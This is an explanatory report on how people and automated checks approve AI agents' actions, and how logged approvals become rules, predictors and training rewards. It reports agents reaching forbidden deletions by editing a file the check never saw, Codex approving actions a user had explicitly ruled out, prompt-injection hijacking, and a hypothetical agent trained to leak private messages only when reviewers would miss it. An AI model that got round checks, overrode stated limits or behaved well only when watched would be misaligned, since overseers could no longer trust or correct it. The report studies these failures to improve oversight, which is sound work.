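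### Why a stress test found far more misses

An independent test in April 2026 produced a much worse figure. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AmPermBench from 128 deliberately vague requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. For example, a user might ask the agent to clear "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers when some of the jobs in that range belonged to a colleague. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that affected a forbidden target (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted ones.

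Part of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from actions that never reached the check. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect. These edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. The check missed 64 of the 91 actions that did reach it, or 70.3%.

The benchmark's workload was also much harder because it put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases were accidents in ordinary work. Ji and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two rates directly.

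A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found that the automatic checks usually had no access to the rule being broken. This is another explanation for the approvals, and it matters more for anyone designing an approval gate. The study ran the benchmark on newer versions of Claude Code, on Codex and on Qwen Code, whose checks approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions respectively. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in the benchmark's answer key but not in the user's request or in anything the agent's tools had returned.

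The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, for example that the agent may delete only Alex's files in the development area that belong to one named component. They ran the same recorded actions through the checks again, with and without this sentence.

| Product | Forbidden actions missed, original request | Forbidden actions missed, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
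|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% (two runs) | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model did not reliably help. In Claude Code, it cut misses from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to answer any second-stage requests, and the software counts a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

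The agents also behaved better with a stated scope, proposing no forbidden action in 384 new runs. Yang and colleagues took the sentences stating that scope from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, which a company's rules seldom are. Still, the lesson applies to human reviewers. Even an alert clerk cannot enforce a rule they have never heard of, such as the finance director's wish for a phone call before the company uses new bank details.

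Stating a rule did not stop Codex from approving some forbidden actions. Codex rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run where the user had stated the scope, it gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually remarking that the action was reversible or small. Codex was in effect applying its own risk tolerance to a rule that the user had stated without exceptions.

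### Why people approve dangerous actions

In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue, the usual explanation, can account for only part of the problem.

Habituation may begin well before reviewers are tired. People who repeatedly see the same kind of harmless prompt start to answer it automatically. Salerno and colleagues suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If so, thirty approvals in a row are poor evidence that a reviewer has judged the agent reliable.

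Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, also makes reviewers more likely to approve a dangerous action. The agent has already proposed the action when the reviewer sees the prompt, so agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means finding a reason and perhaps delaying the work.

People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Later work by the same group found that rarity mainly makes people more willing to answer "nothing there", rather than less able to tell a target from the clutter.

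Studies of agent approvals show a similar contrast, although they differ in many other ways.

| Study | Reviewers | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Browser game | Players in over 40,000 runs | About 34% | About two-thirds |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 39% | 59.6% |
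| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45.0% |

In the game from Wauters (2026), *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some were threats. The rarity of bad requests cannot be the only influence on the refusal rate, because the rate does not rise steadily with their share, and because Yan counted actions that nobody had requested, many of them harmless.

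Reviewers also catch some kinds of action more often than others. Of the 34 participants in Yan's study who decided on every action, only 4 blocked an unrequested call to the airport, while 27 blocked a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Players of the game missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. People can recognise such commands when they are looking for them, so Anthropic's testers probably missed theirs because they weren't looking. The payments clerk, who might meet five frauds a year, has even less reason to expect one.

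The loss of skill that Bainbridge described in 1983 happens over years. A clerk who no longer matches invoices by hand may forget what Lindqvist's usually look like, and a clerk hired after the agent arrived may never have known. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise the actions an agent takes. Experiments that last one session cannot show whether people will adapt.

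### Sending fewer requests

Software can drastically cut the number of approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex in use at OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user, but an automatic reviewer approved 713 of them. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

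It is less certain that people read the remaining requests more carefully. In Yan's experiment, participants who decided on ten actions approved a slightly larger share of the unrequested ones than participants who decided on all 18. A session that short may not tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit over a working day. But if Anthropic's early-session figure is a guide, removing fatigue would raise the catch rate only to about 17%.

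The more dependable benefit may be that people leave the approval gate on, which matters even if it catches few dangerous actions, because it catches none when turned off. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant interruptions drive users to Codex's Full Access mode, which enforces no rules.

The kind of action the software leaves in the queue matters, as well as the number. In OpenAI's snapshot, the automatic reviewer had already refused the three actions that reached a person, so the person had good reason to expect trouble. If the payments company's software silently blocked every suspicious payment and sent the clerk a sample of the rest, the clerk would see fewer frauds than before, and Wolfe's results suggest the clerk would miss a larger share of them.

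### Recording a view before seeing the agent's

A reviewer can decide what the answer should be before seeing what the agent proposes. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two related designs in a 2021 experiment, in which a simulated AI advised people on which ingredients to replace in a meal. In the first design, people made their own choice and could revise it after seeing the advice. In the second, they had to wait for the advice, and in the third, they had to ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced, but did not eliminate, people's acceptance of wrong advice, compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most.

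Participants also tended to dislike the designs that most reduced their overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this tension between user satisfaction and effective oversight. A company that chose its approval screen by staff preference might therefore pick the one with which reviewers catch the fewest dangerous actions.

For a payment, the clerk should record something they can look up, because they may answer "Would you approve this?" with a guess. If the screen asks the clerk to type the last four digits of Lindqvist's account from the 2024 contract, the clerk will enter 2093, and the software can then show that the agent's payment would go to an account ending in 4471.

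### Planted test requests

An organisation can't tell from approval rates whether its reviewers are paying attention, because a rate of 99% could be right if nearly all requests are harmless. To measure what share of dangerous requests reviewers catch, someone has to know which requests are dangerous.

A planted test request is a known bad request that has no real effect. Anthropic's experiment essentially gave one to each tester. Airport security has used this method for many years. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then tells the screener that the image was a test. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for people who review agents' actions. A reviewer who missed a test would take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

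Suppose the payments company holds 50 requests a day for the clerk to review and plants one false request a week, or 50 a year. If the clerk refuses 30 of the planted requests in a year, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%. This estimate is imprecise, but at five real frauds a year, the company would need a decade to collect as many examples.

One test a week may be too few to keep the clerk alert, because bad requests would still make up fewer than one in 200 of those the clerk sees, well below the lowest rate in Wolfe's 2005 study. Raising the share to one in ten would take more than five tests a day. Short drills may take less work. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues reported that brief practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer targets when targets became rare again. The clerk could start each Monday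 with ten practice requests, several of them fraudulent, and see the answers straight away.

The test harness must discard a planted fraudulent payment even if the clerk approves it. The log must also mark the payment as a test, because software that learns from the log could otherwise treat a mistaken approval as a sign that the company accepts such payments.

A test of reviewers should also track how many harmless requests they refuse, because a reviewer can easily pass by refusing everything unfamiliar. In Wauters' game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

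### Rotation and a second reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between versions of the same task with and without AI, but they give no figures for how much these measures raise the catch rate on agent approvals. Breaks and short shifts address fatigue, so their effect may be limited for the same reason that a shorter queue's is. Rotation can do harm if a clerk who knows the suppliers hands over to one who doesn't.

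Working without the agent has a different purpose, to preserve skill. If the clerk processes one batch of invoices by hand each week, they will remember what a normal invoice looks like and may discover mistakes the agent has been making.

Two reviewers who each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests would between them catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²) if their mistakes were independent. The combined rate is likely to be lower, because mistakes are rarely independent. Both reviewers see the same screen, and each may relax because they expect the other to be checking.

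Based on Anthropic's figures, adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have raised the catch rate for dangerous commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers refused six of those 116, which would have brought the total stopped to 943. They refused about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so those commands seem to have been harder for people too.

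A second reviewer adds more if they make a different check from the first. One person could match the invoice to the order while another phones the supplier, and neither should see the other's answer until both have finished. Mitchell and colleagues also advise against letting anyone approve an action they benefit from. At the payments company, a buyer who urgently needs Lindqvist's paper should not be the second person to approve its invoice.

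### Automatic checks first, people for the gravest actions

The evidence favours having software review the many ordinary requests and people review the few actions that could do the most harm. AI agent products are moving in this direction. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, unless a setting specifies otherwise. Administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off. An organisation that has never set a default may therefore change who reviews its agents' actions by installing an update.

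Anthropic advises people to review the most serious actions themselves, but its own testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. The advice makes sense only if reviewing a serious action differs from clicking through a prompt. Anthropic drew this distinction in March, when it wrote that auto mode is better than having no prompts but may be worse for someone who approves every action carefully.

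At the payments company, a fixed rule can enforce the phone call before any payment to new bank details. A model checks for less clear-cut problems, such as an invoice that resembles one already paid. The clerk handles only the few payments that the rule or the model holds, and so has time to make the call. The software cannot replace that call by rereading the invoice.

Automatic checks also need testing. In trials without human reviewers, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to track where files came from detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so about one in nine would have reached a reviewer without a warning. A clerk who believes the software has already removed the bad payments may approve the rest faster than they would without it.

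### Surveillance and gaming

An organisation has to monitor reviewers to find out whether they are attentive. Software can record how long a clerk looked at each request, which documents they opened, how often they disagreed with the agent and which planted tests they missed. Mitchell and colleagues propose several of these measures, but acknowledge that they are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. A clerk who fears a poor appraisal might refuse doubtful payments to protect themselves, which could leave legitimate suppliers unpaid.

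The company can limit this by telling staff that tests exist, but not when, and by using the results to improve screens and workloads before blaming anyone. Reporting results only for whole teams protects individuals in a large department, but not a clerk who does all the reviewing alone.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to aim for it. If the company rewards longer viewing times, the clerk can leave requests open while doing something else, and if it counts opened documents, the clerk can open them all without reading them. Planted tests are harder to game, but if they all involve an unknown supplier and a round sum, the clerk will learn to spot the tests and still miss a fraud like the Lindqvist payment.

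Managers also have reasons to inflate the catch rate. A finance director who wants to show the board that review works could plant only obvious fakes and report a catch rate of 95%. Someone who does not run the payments process, such as an internal auditor, should therefore write the tests, base them on frauds that have succeeded elsewhere, and report both the catch rate and the share of harmless payments that reviewers refused.

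## How do logged approvals become rules and predictions?

The clerk's answers go into a log whether or not the clerk read the requests. Software can use that log to decide which payments the clerk sees next month, without retraining the agent's model. The simplest method saves an answer as a rule. Another puts past answers into the model's prompt, and the most complex trains a separate model to predict the clerk's answers.

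### Saving an answer as a rule

When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, the options include "Yes" and "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". According to Anthropic's documentation, the second option adds a line to a settings file in the project's folder. From then on, Claude Code runs any "npm test" command in that project without asking, including in every later session.

The harness enforces these rules, so nothing the model writes can widen one. It first checks rules that forbid an action, then rules that require asking the developer, then rules that allow it, and stops at the first match. A menu lists every saved rule, and if the developer deletes one, the change applies from the next tool call.

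How much a rule covers is harder to judge. The asterisk stands for any text, so "git log *" only lets the agent read a project's history, while "git *" lets it do everything that program can do. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow, but rules that people write by hand lack this protection. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reported that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, but did not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Allowing Python in effect allows everything, because the agent can write any action as a Python program.

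Codex keeps a similar file of approved commands. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex may propose a rule itself, in which case the software that needs the permission also drafts it. The documentation advises users to check such proposals carefully before accepting them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise rules, because broad ones "often erase the very boundary" that the automatic reviewer protects.

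Suppose the clerk at the payments company had clicked "always allow" on one of Lindqvist's invoices in September, before the bank details changed. The outcome in October would depend on what the software had saved from that click.

| Saved rule | Does the €8,400 payment to the new account run unasked? |
|---|---|
| Pay Lindqvist Paper at the account ending 2093, up to €10,000 per invoice | No |
| Pay Lindqvist Paper | Yes |
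| Use the payment tool | Yes, and so does a payment to anyone else |

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of a tired office worker who grants an agent permission to search files for pricing data. The permission remains after the task ends, and the software can't distinguish a later malicious search from the original one. A permission for a file tool likewise covers both listing and deleting files. The paper's system, Conleash, therefore offers narrower choices, such as searching only the sales folder. For email, it ties the permission to both the recipient and the source of the attachment.

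Yan describes a system called Janus, which turns one decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, Yan reports, a rule that suited one case might not fit the next. Software must also work out which tools are covered by a plain-language rule such as "never delete anything". Yan's proxy used a language model for this, and in a simulation it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Referring uncertain classifications to the user reduced that only to 11%, because the model assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes.

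### Putting past decisions in the prompt

Software can also store a decision as text and add it to the model's prompt when a similar task comes up. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that does this. In the paper's demonstration, the agent paused to ask how a new function should receive its input. The developer chose the option that matched the existing code and added some advice on style. In the next session, the software retrieved that advice for a related task, and the agent did not ask about the design again.

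The clerk could benefit in the same way. If the clerk refuses an invoice and comments, "Lindqvist's price includes delivery", the software could retrieve that comment the next time Lindqvist bills for delivery. The agent might then query the charge before proposing a payment.

Retrieved text can include a reason, which a saved rule usually can't. But the model may fail to follow it, which was also the weakness of Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent. Hedwig therefore uses retrieved text only to guide the agent's work, and uses separate software to determine what may run.

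### Predicting the reviewer's answer

That software describes each proposed action with 13 numbers, called features. They include the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, how risky that type of change is, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. They also include whether the action involves security, whether earlier changes failed their tests, and the model's stated confidence.

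Hedwig estimates the chance of approval using logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. After each decision, the software adjusts the weights so that the score would have been closer to the developer's answer. The designers set the initial weights based on their judgement about risk, and each project then keeps its own set. Five approvals on a minor file make later questions about that file less likely, while three refusals on a file that other programs depend on make questions about it more likely.

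The score leads to one of three outcomes. In the demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 ran silently and appeared only in a summary at the end of the session. Actions between 0.20 and 0.90 also ran, but Hedwig flagged them for the developer to inspect afterwards. Only actions below 0.20 stopped and waited for an answer. Hedwig would therefore run an action with only a 30% predicted chance of approval. That may be acceptable for code, because the developer can restore it and Hedwig runs the project's tests on every approved change. It would be a poor design for payments, because inspecting a payment afterwards does not bring the money back.

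Hard limits are separate from the learned weights, and Hedwig checks them first. If a developer types "never write to files under config/prod/", Hedwig shows its interpretation of the rule, asks for confirmation and then blocks such changes whatever their score. The developer can also withdraw trust from one topic with a single command. Hedwig then asks about every later change in that area, however many the developer approved before, and leaves the rest of the record intact.

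The agent's model has no access to the scores or the weights, so it can't tailor its requests to them, but it does supply one of the inputs, its stated confidence. When Shukla and colleagues trained the software on decisions by three invented developers, the weight on confidence shifted towards approval for all three. An agent that overstates its confidence could therefore face fewer questions.

A developer can inspect Hedwig's weights, but they are difficult to interpret. In the paper, a cautious developer refused risky types of change and a permissive one accepted them. As the paper describes the signs, the weight on these changes shifted towards approval for the cautious developer and towards asking first for the permissive one, the reverse of what one would expect. The paper may describe the signs wrongly, or the software may have attributed the refusals to a related feature, such as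 the number of earlier refusals.

### One weight, worked by hand

A much simpler model with one weight, w, shows how the learning works. Suppose it covers only Lindqvist's invoices, and the company lets a payment run unasked once the predicted chance of approval, p, passes 0.70. The prediction is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

After each answer, the software updates the weight with a step size of 0.5, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0:

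new w = w + 0.5 × (answer − p)

When w is 0, the prediction is 0.50. The first approval raises w by 0.5 × (1 − 0.50), or 0.25, and the prediction rises to 0.56.

| Clerk's answer | New weight | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0.500 |
| Approve | 0.250 | 0.562 |
| Approve | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Approve | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Approve | 0.832 | 0.697 |
| Approve | 0.983 | 0.728 |
| Refuse | 0.619 | 0.650 |

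The fifth approval raises the prediction above 0.70, and the software stops requesting approval. With no request for the clerk to refuse, the refusal in the last row has to come from another source, such as a spot check or a payment the clerk cancels after being notified. Without one of these, the software gets no new evidence about Lindqvist, even if the supplier's circumstances change.

The refusal changes the weight more than twice as much as the fifth approval did, because the software had predicted an approval. Even so, two more approvals bring the prediction back to 0.72. If the clerk opened the invoice only before refusing, two approvals made without checking are enough to offset the only decision the clerk checked.

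The number of approvals needed depends heavily on the threshold. With the same step size, it would take 20 in a row to pass 0.90, the level at which Hedwig runs an action silently.

If a learned score uses 13 features, an approval changes the weight of every feature present in the request. If one feature marked amounts under €500, approving a small invoice from Lindqvist would also raise the score of small invoices from suppliers the clerk has never dealt with. An advantage of saved rules is that people can list in advance everything the rules will let through, which nobody can do for a learned score.

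### A test on invented developers

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks involving 11 file changes. They had no real users, so they wrote 20 decisions for each of two imaginary developers, one cautious and one permissive, and ran the decisions through the software three times. Another language model then judged which of the 11 changes each developer would have wanted to see.

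According to the judge, the cautious developer would want to see four changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code asked about none without instructions. When the researchers gave it the cautious developer's preferences as written instructions, it asked about only two of the four and skipped two of exactly the kind it had been instructed to ask about.

The judge thought no questions were necessary for the permissive developer. Claude Code asked none, but Hedwig asked four, partly because it keeps checking certain structural changes even for developers it has learned to trust. Hedwig asked the developer with the opposite personality six questions, only two more.

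The researchers ran each condition once and call the result illustrative. They left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, which don't depend on the developer's preferences but would have given the developer a chance to stop an edit. The test shows that past decisions can change how often the software requests approval, but not whether real developers would be safer or less tired. Hedwig does not yet use whether a change is reversible as a feature.

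### How well software predicts real people

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested prediction on answers from 205 people recruited online. They asked participants to imagine training a personal assistant and decide whether it could share items such as a passport number or a calendar entry to complete a task. Participants could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or never share.

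The predictor combined two methods. A language model read the person's earlier decisions and details such as age, education and attitude to privacy. A second program, similar to those used by film recommendation services, looked for other participants who had made similar choices and passed its most confident suggestions to the language model.

The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It was 94.4% accurate on the 25.9% of cases where it was most confident, but a person would still have had to decide the other three-quarters. Accuracy rose from 66.9% with no past decisions to 77.7% with decisions from only one to four earlier tasks.

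These figures are less impressive when compared with a program that always gives the same answer. About 69% of the decisions in the test were permissions to share, so a program that always answered "share" would have beaten the predictor that had no history. In Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a program that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time without blocking any actions.

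The test also left out every "this time" answer, so Wu and colleagues measured accuracy only on requests where people had firm views. On average, participants chose "always" or "never" for only about 45% of requests. The requests people hesitated over are probably harder to predict, and they may be the ones a person most needs to review.

The predictor would have shared 15.2% of the items that people wanted to withhold, or 25.4% when it had only one to four earlier tasks to learn from. This is the more informative figure because wrongly withholding an item leads to an extra question or an unfinished task, whereas wrongly sharing one may give a dishonest tool the user's passport number, which the user can't get back by revoking the permission later.

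Suppose the clerk at the payments company would refuse 20 payments a year, averaging €2,000 each. A predictor with the same error rate would approve about three of them. If all three were bad, they would cost €6,000, or 12% of the board's annual limit. This is only an illustration, because Wu and colleagues studied data sharing, not payments. Their predictor was less accurate than its average on financial data (81.5%), and much less accurate on details of payment methods (59.1%). Most of its mistakes on payment methods were wrong refusals, which are safer than wrong approvals.

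People's preferences also varied by domain, which made them hard to transfer from one to another. One participant shared data freely for travel and health but tended to refuse for finance and shopping, and the predictor was right about that person only 49% of the time. A clerk's approvals of travel expenses may likewise be a poor guide to whether the clerk would approve a change of bank details.

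A predictor can match a reviewer perfectly and still be wrong about the risk. When participants mistakenly believed that a task required an item of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. Software trained on such answers would repeat the mistake, and would be scored as correct when tested against the same people's answers. If the clerk misses 86% of fraudulent payments, an accurate model of the clerk will miss about as many.

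### Limits from past runs

Organisations can also use an agent's past runs to set limits on what it does over a whole task. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) bases these limits on records of the agent's own behaviour instead of human approvals. It mainly aims to stop attacks in which hostile instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack the agent. Each step of such an attack may be permitted. For example, an agent may be allowed to restart a service, but restarting it repeatedly can keep it offline.

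The software sorts past tasks into categories. For each category, it records which tools the agent used, how many calls the agent made, how many of those calls changed something or contacted an outsider, and how much text the model processed. It then sets each numerical limit at the 95th percentile of harmless past runs. For example, if 95 of 100 harmless invoice runs made 12 payments or fewer, the limit would be 12.

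When a new request arrives, a language model assigns it to a category and extracts any limits the user stated, such as a maximum of $200 per transfer. Ordinary software enforces the category's limits and the user's while the agent works. It blocks any call that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool outside the category's list. If a call only exceeds a numerical limit from past runs, the software holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider.

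After each such warning, the software multiplies the limit by 1.5 to avoid repeated interruptions. A limit of 12 payments becomes 18, then 27, and about 91 after five warnings. An agent can therefore get past these limits by persisting, although the limits the user stated stay fixed. Du and colleagues suggest that an interactive product could refer the call to the user instead, which would suit payments better.

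RATION performed well on four security benchmarks. On the hardest, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks under attack with RATION than without it. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

Most of this protection came from the limits the user had stated. On a benchmark called AgentDyn, enforcing those limits alone cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of usual tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the numerical limits from past runs lowered it to 1.4%. That last step also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack, from 63.6% to 57.3%.

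Du and colleagues calculated the limits from runs they knew contained no attacks. A company has no such assurance about its own log, and if an agent has paid a duplicate invoice every month, those payments will be part of the normal pattern. The 95th percentile also describes only what the agent usually did, not whether anyone with authority over the company's risk considered it acceptable.

### What an approval is evidence of

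People who build rules and predictions from logged approvals assume that an approval expresses what the reviewer wants. Salerno and colleagues dispute this, arguing that software should not treat repeated clicks on "allow" as sufficient evidence that a person wants the same decision made automatically in future.

In a survey, 33.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions about permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver. In a log, these approvals would look the same as careful ones.

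Other answers suggest that some approvals do express trust. Of the same 107 people, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a request when experience or reputation had given them confidence in the tool or its supplier. The study relies on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, so it can't establish what proportion of approvals are careless. Software that learns from approvals needs that proportion but can't derive it from the approvals alone.

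Refusals are ambiguous too. If the clerk refuses Lindqvist's payment because nobody has phoned the supplier, a predictor may wrongly learn that the clerk distrusts Lindqvist or dislikes payments over €8,000. A short list of reasons beside the refuse button would help prevent this.

Hedwig shows how easily an approval rate can mislead. Once a developer approves at least 90% of actions, Hedwig infers a preference for fewer questions and stops asking about low-risk plans, though it still checks plans that touch sensitive areas. Claude Code's average approval rate is 97%, so a typical user would meet this threshold. A developer who approves everything unread would also meet it, but one who reads carefully and refuses three actions in 20 would not. Shukla and colleagues suggest giving recent decisions more weight, which would help the software follow real changes of preference. However, decisions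 a developer made while tired one week would then also count for more than careful decisions from earlier months.

Hedwig does record how carefully developers review changes, and a company could use such records to count hasty approvals less. In the one-weight example, suppose the software used a step size of 0.5 when the clerk had opened the invoice and 0.1 when the clerk had not. Five approvals of unopened invoices would then raise the prediction from 0.50 to only 0.56, and the software would keep asking for approval. This correction would miss invoices that the clerk opened but did not read, and it would be impossible with a log that records only who approved a payment and when.

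## What happens when a model is trained to win approval?

Hedwig's predictor changes which actions reach the reviewer but doesn't change the agent's model. A developer can also use logged decisions to train the model itself, so that its next version proposes different actions or describes them differently. A clerk can delete a bad standing permission from a menu, but can't remove what a model has learned from a year of approvals this way.

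### How decisions become training data

An approval or refusal can serve as a reward, a number that training is designed to increase. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different actions, and training makes actions with higher rewards more likely.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model to suggest edits that programmers will accept by pressing a key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. Making a suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

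The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly stopped making suggestions that people would have rejected. This improvement depends on whether programmers can judge a short edit at a glance and undo it later.

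The developer also has to decide what counts as a refusal. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same idea, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer does not accept it within ten seconds, even if the programmer has only looked away. Similarly, if a payments company treated every expired request as a refusal, it would train its agent on "refusals" that happened only because the clerk was on holiday.

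Two answers about the same task can form a preference pair. Suppose the clerk refuses to pay Lindqvist at the account ending 4471 and then approves a payment to the account ending 2093. The developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to give the approved version a higher score. If the two versions score r₁ and r₂, a common formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). The developer then uses the scores as rewards for the agent, which is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model can also score requests that nobody reviewed, so the clerk's habits may influence many more examples than the clerk saw.

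An edit is more informative than a refusal because it contains the right answer. If the clerk replaces 4471 with 2093, the developer can train the model to produce the corrected call given the same invoice and email. But the log contains corrections only for mistakes the clerk noticed, so a fraudulent payment the clerk approved unchanged looks like an example to imitate.

### How strongly approvals discourage harm

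Suppose an approval earns 1 and a refusal earns 0. A reviewer who refuses a share f of harmless actions gives them an average reward of 1 − f. If the same reviewer refuses a share d of harmful actions, those earn 1 − d. The pressure against harm is the difference between the two averages:

**(1 − f) − (1 − d) = d − f**

Claude Code users reject about 3% of individual permission requests. Most of those requests are harmless, so this rate is a reasonable stand-in for f. The table combines it with a hypothetical careful reviewer and with the catch rates of Anthropic's testers.

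| Reviewer | Catch rate (d) | Average reward, harmless action | Average reward, harmful action | Pressure against harm (d − f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Testers overall | 0.136 | 0.97 | 0.864 | 0.106 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

In the last row, a harmful action earns almost as much as a harmless one. A difference of 0.02 is also hard to tell from chance. Detecting it would take more than ten times as many harmful examples as detecting a difference of 0.106, and a company that sees five frauds a year has very few. If a reviewer refused harmless actions more often than harmful ones, the difference would be negative and training would favour harmful actions.

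This model leaves out a good deal. For one thing, d is an average over different kinds of harm. Suppose one harmful action in five is obvious and reviewers catch 60% of those, while the other four are subtle and reviewers catch 2%. The overall catch rate is still 13.6%, but the pressure against obvious harm is 0.57 and against subtle harm −0.01. Training on these approvals would teach the model to avoid deleting the customer database but would do nothing to stop it paying a plausible-looking account.

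The model also leaves out what the agent gains by finishing its task. Suppose the developer adds 0.2 to the reward whenever an invoice gets paid. Holding Lindqvist's invoice until somebody phones the supplier earns 0.97. Paying the new account earns 1.2 if the reviewer approves, or about 1.04 on average at a catch rate of 13.6%, so the bonus makes the risky payment the better choice. A careful reviewer with a 90% catch rate would lower the payment's average reward to 0.12.

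The option to do nothing is also missing. When a refusal carries no penalty, the agent never loses by asking, however bad the request. A developer could borrow Tab's method and set the rewards at 0.1 for an approval and −0.9 for a refusal, so that a request has a positive expected reward only if its chance of approval is above 90%. At the testers' overall catch rate, a harmful request would then earn −0.036 on average, and the model would learn to avoid it, though only narrowly. At the late-session rate, it would earn +0.05 on average, and the model would learn to make it.

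The formula does not include the size of a loss either, so an approved mistake earns 1 whether it loses €84 or €84,000. It also omits the model's other training, which may already make the model reluctant to do harm.

Perhaps most seriously, a model trained to win approval may behave differently depending on whether a reviewer would notice. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that negotiates by email and must never disclose private messages. One version never forwards them, while another forwards them only when nobody would notice and doing so closes the deal. The two behave identically where reviewers would catch a disclosure, but where reviewers would miss it, the second earns more reward because it closes deals that the first leaves stalled. Where nobody scores the agent's behaviour, training has no information about either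 version.

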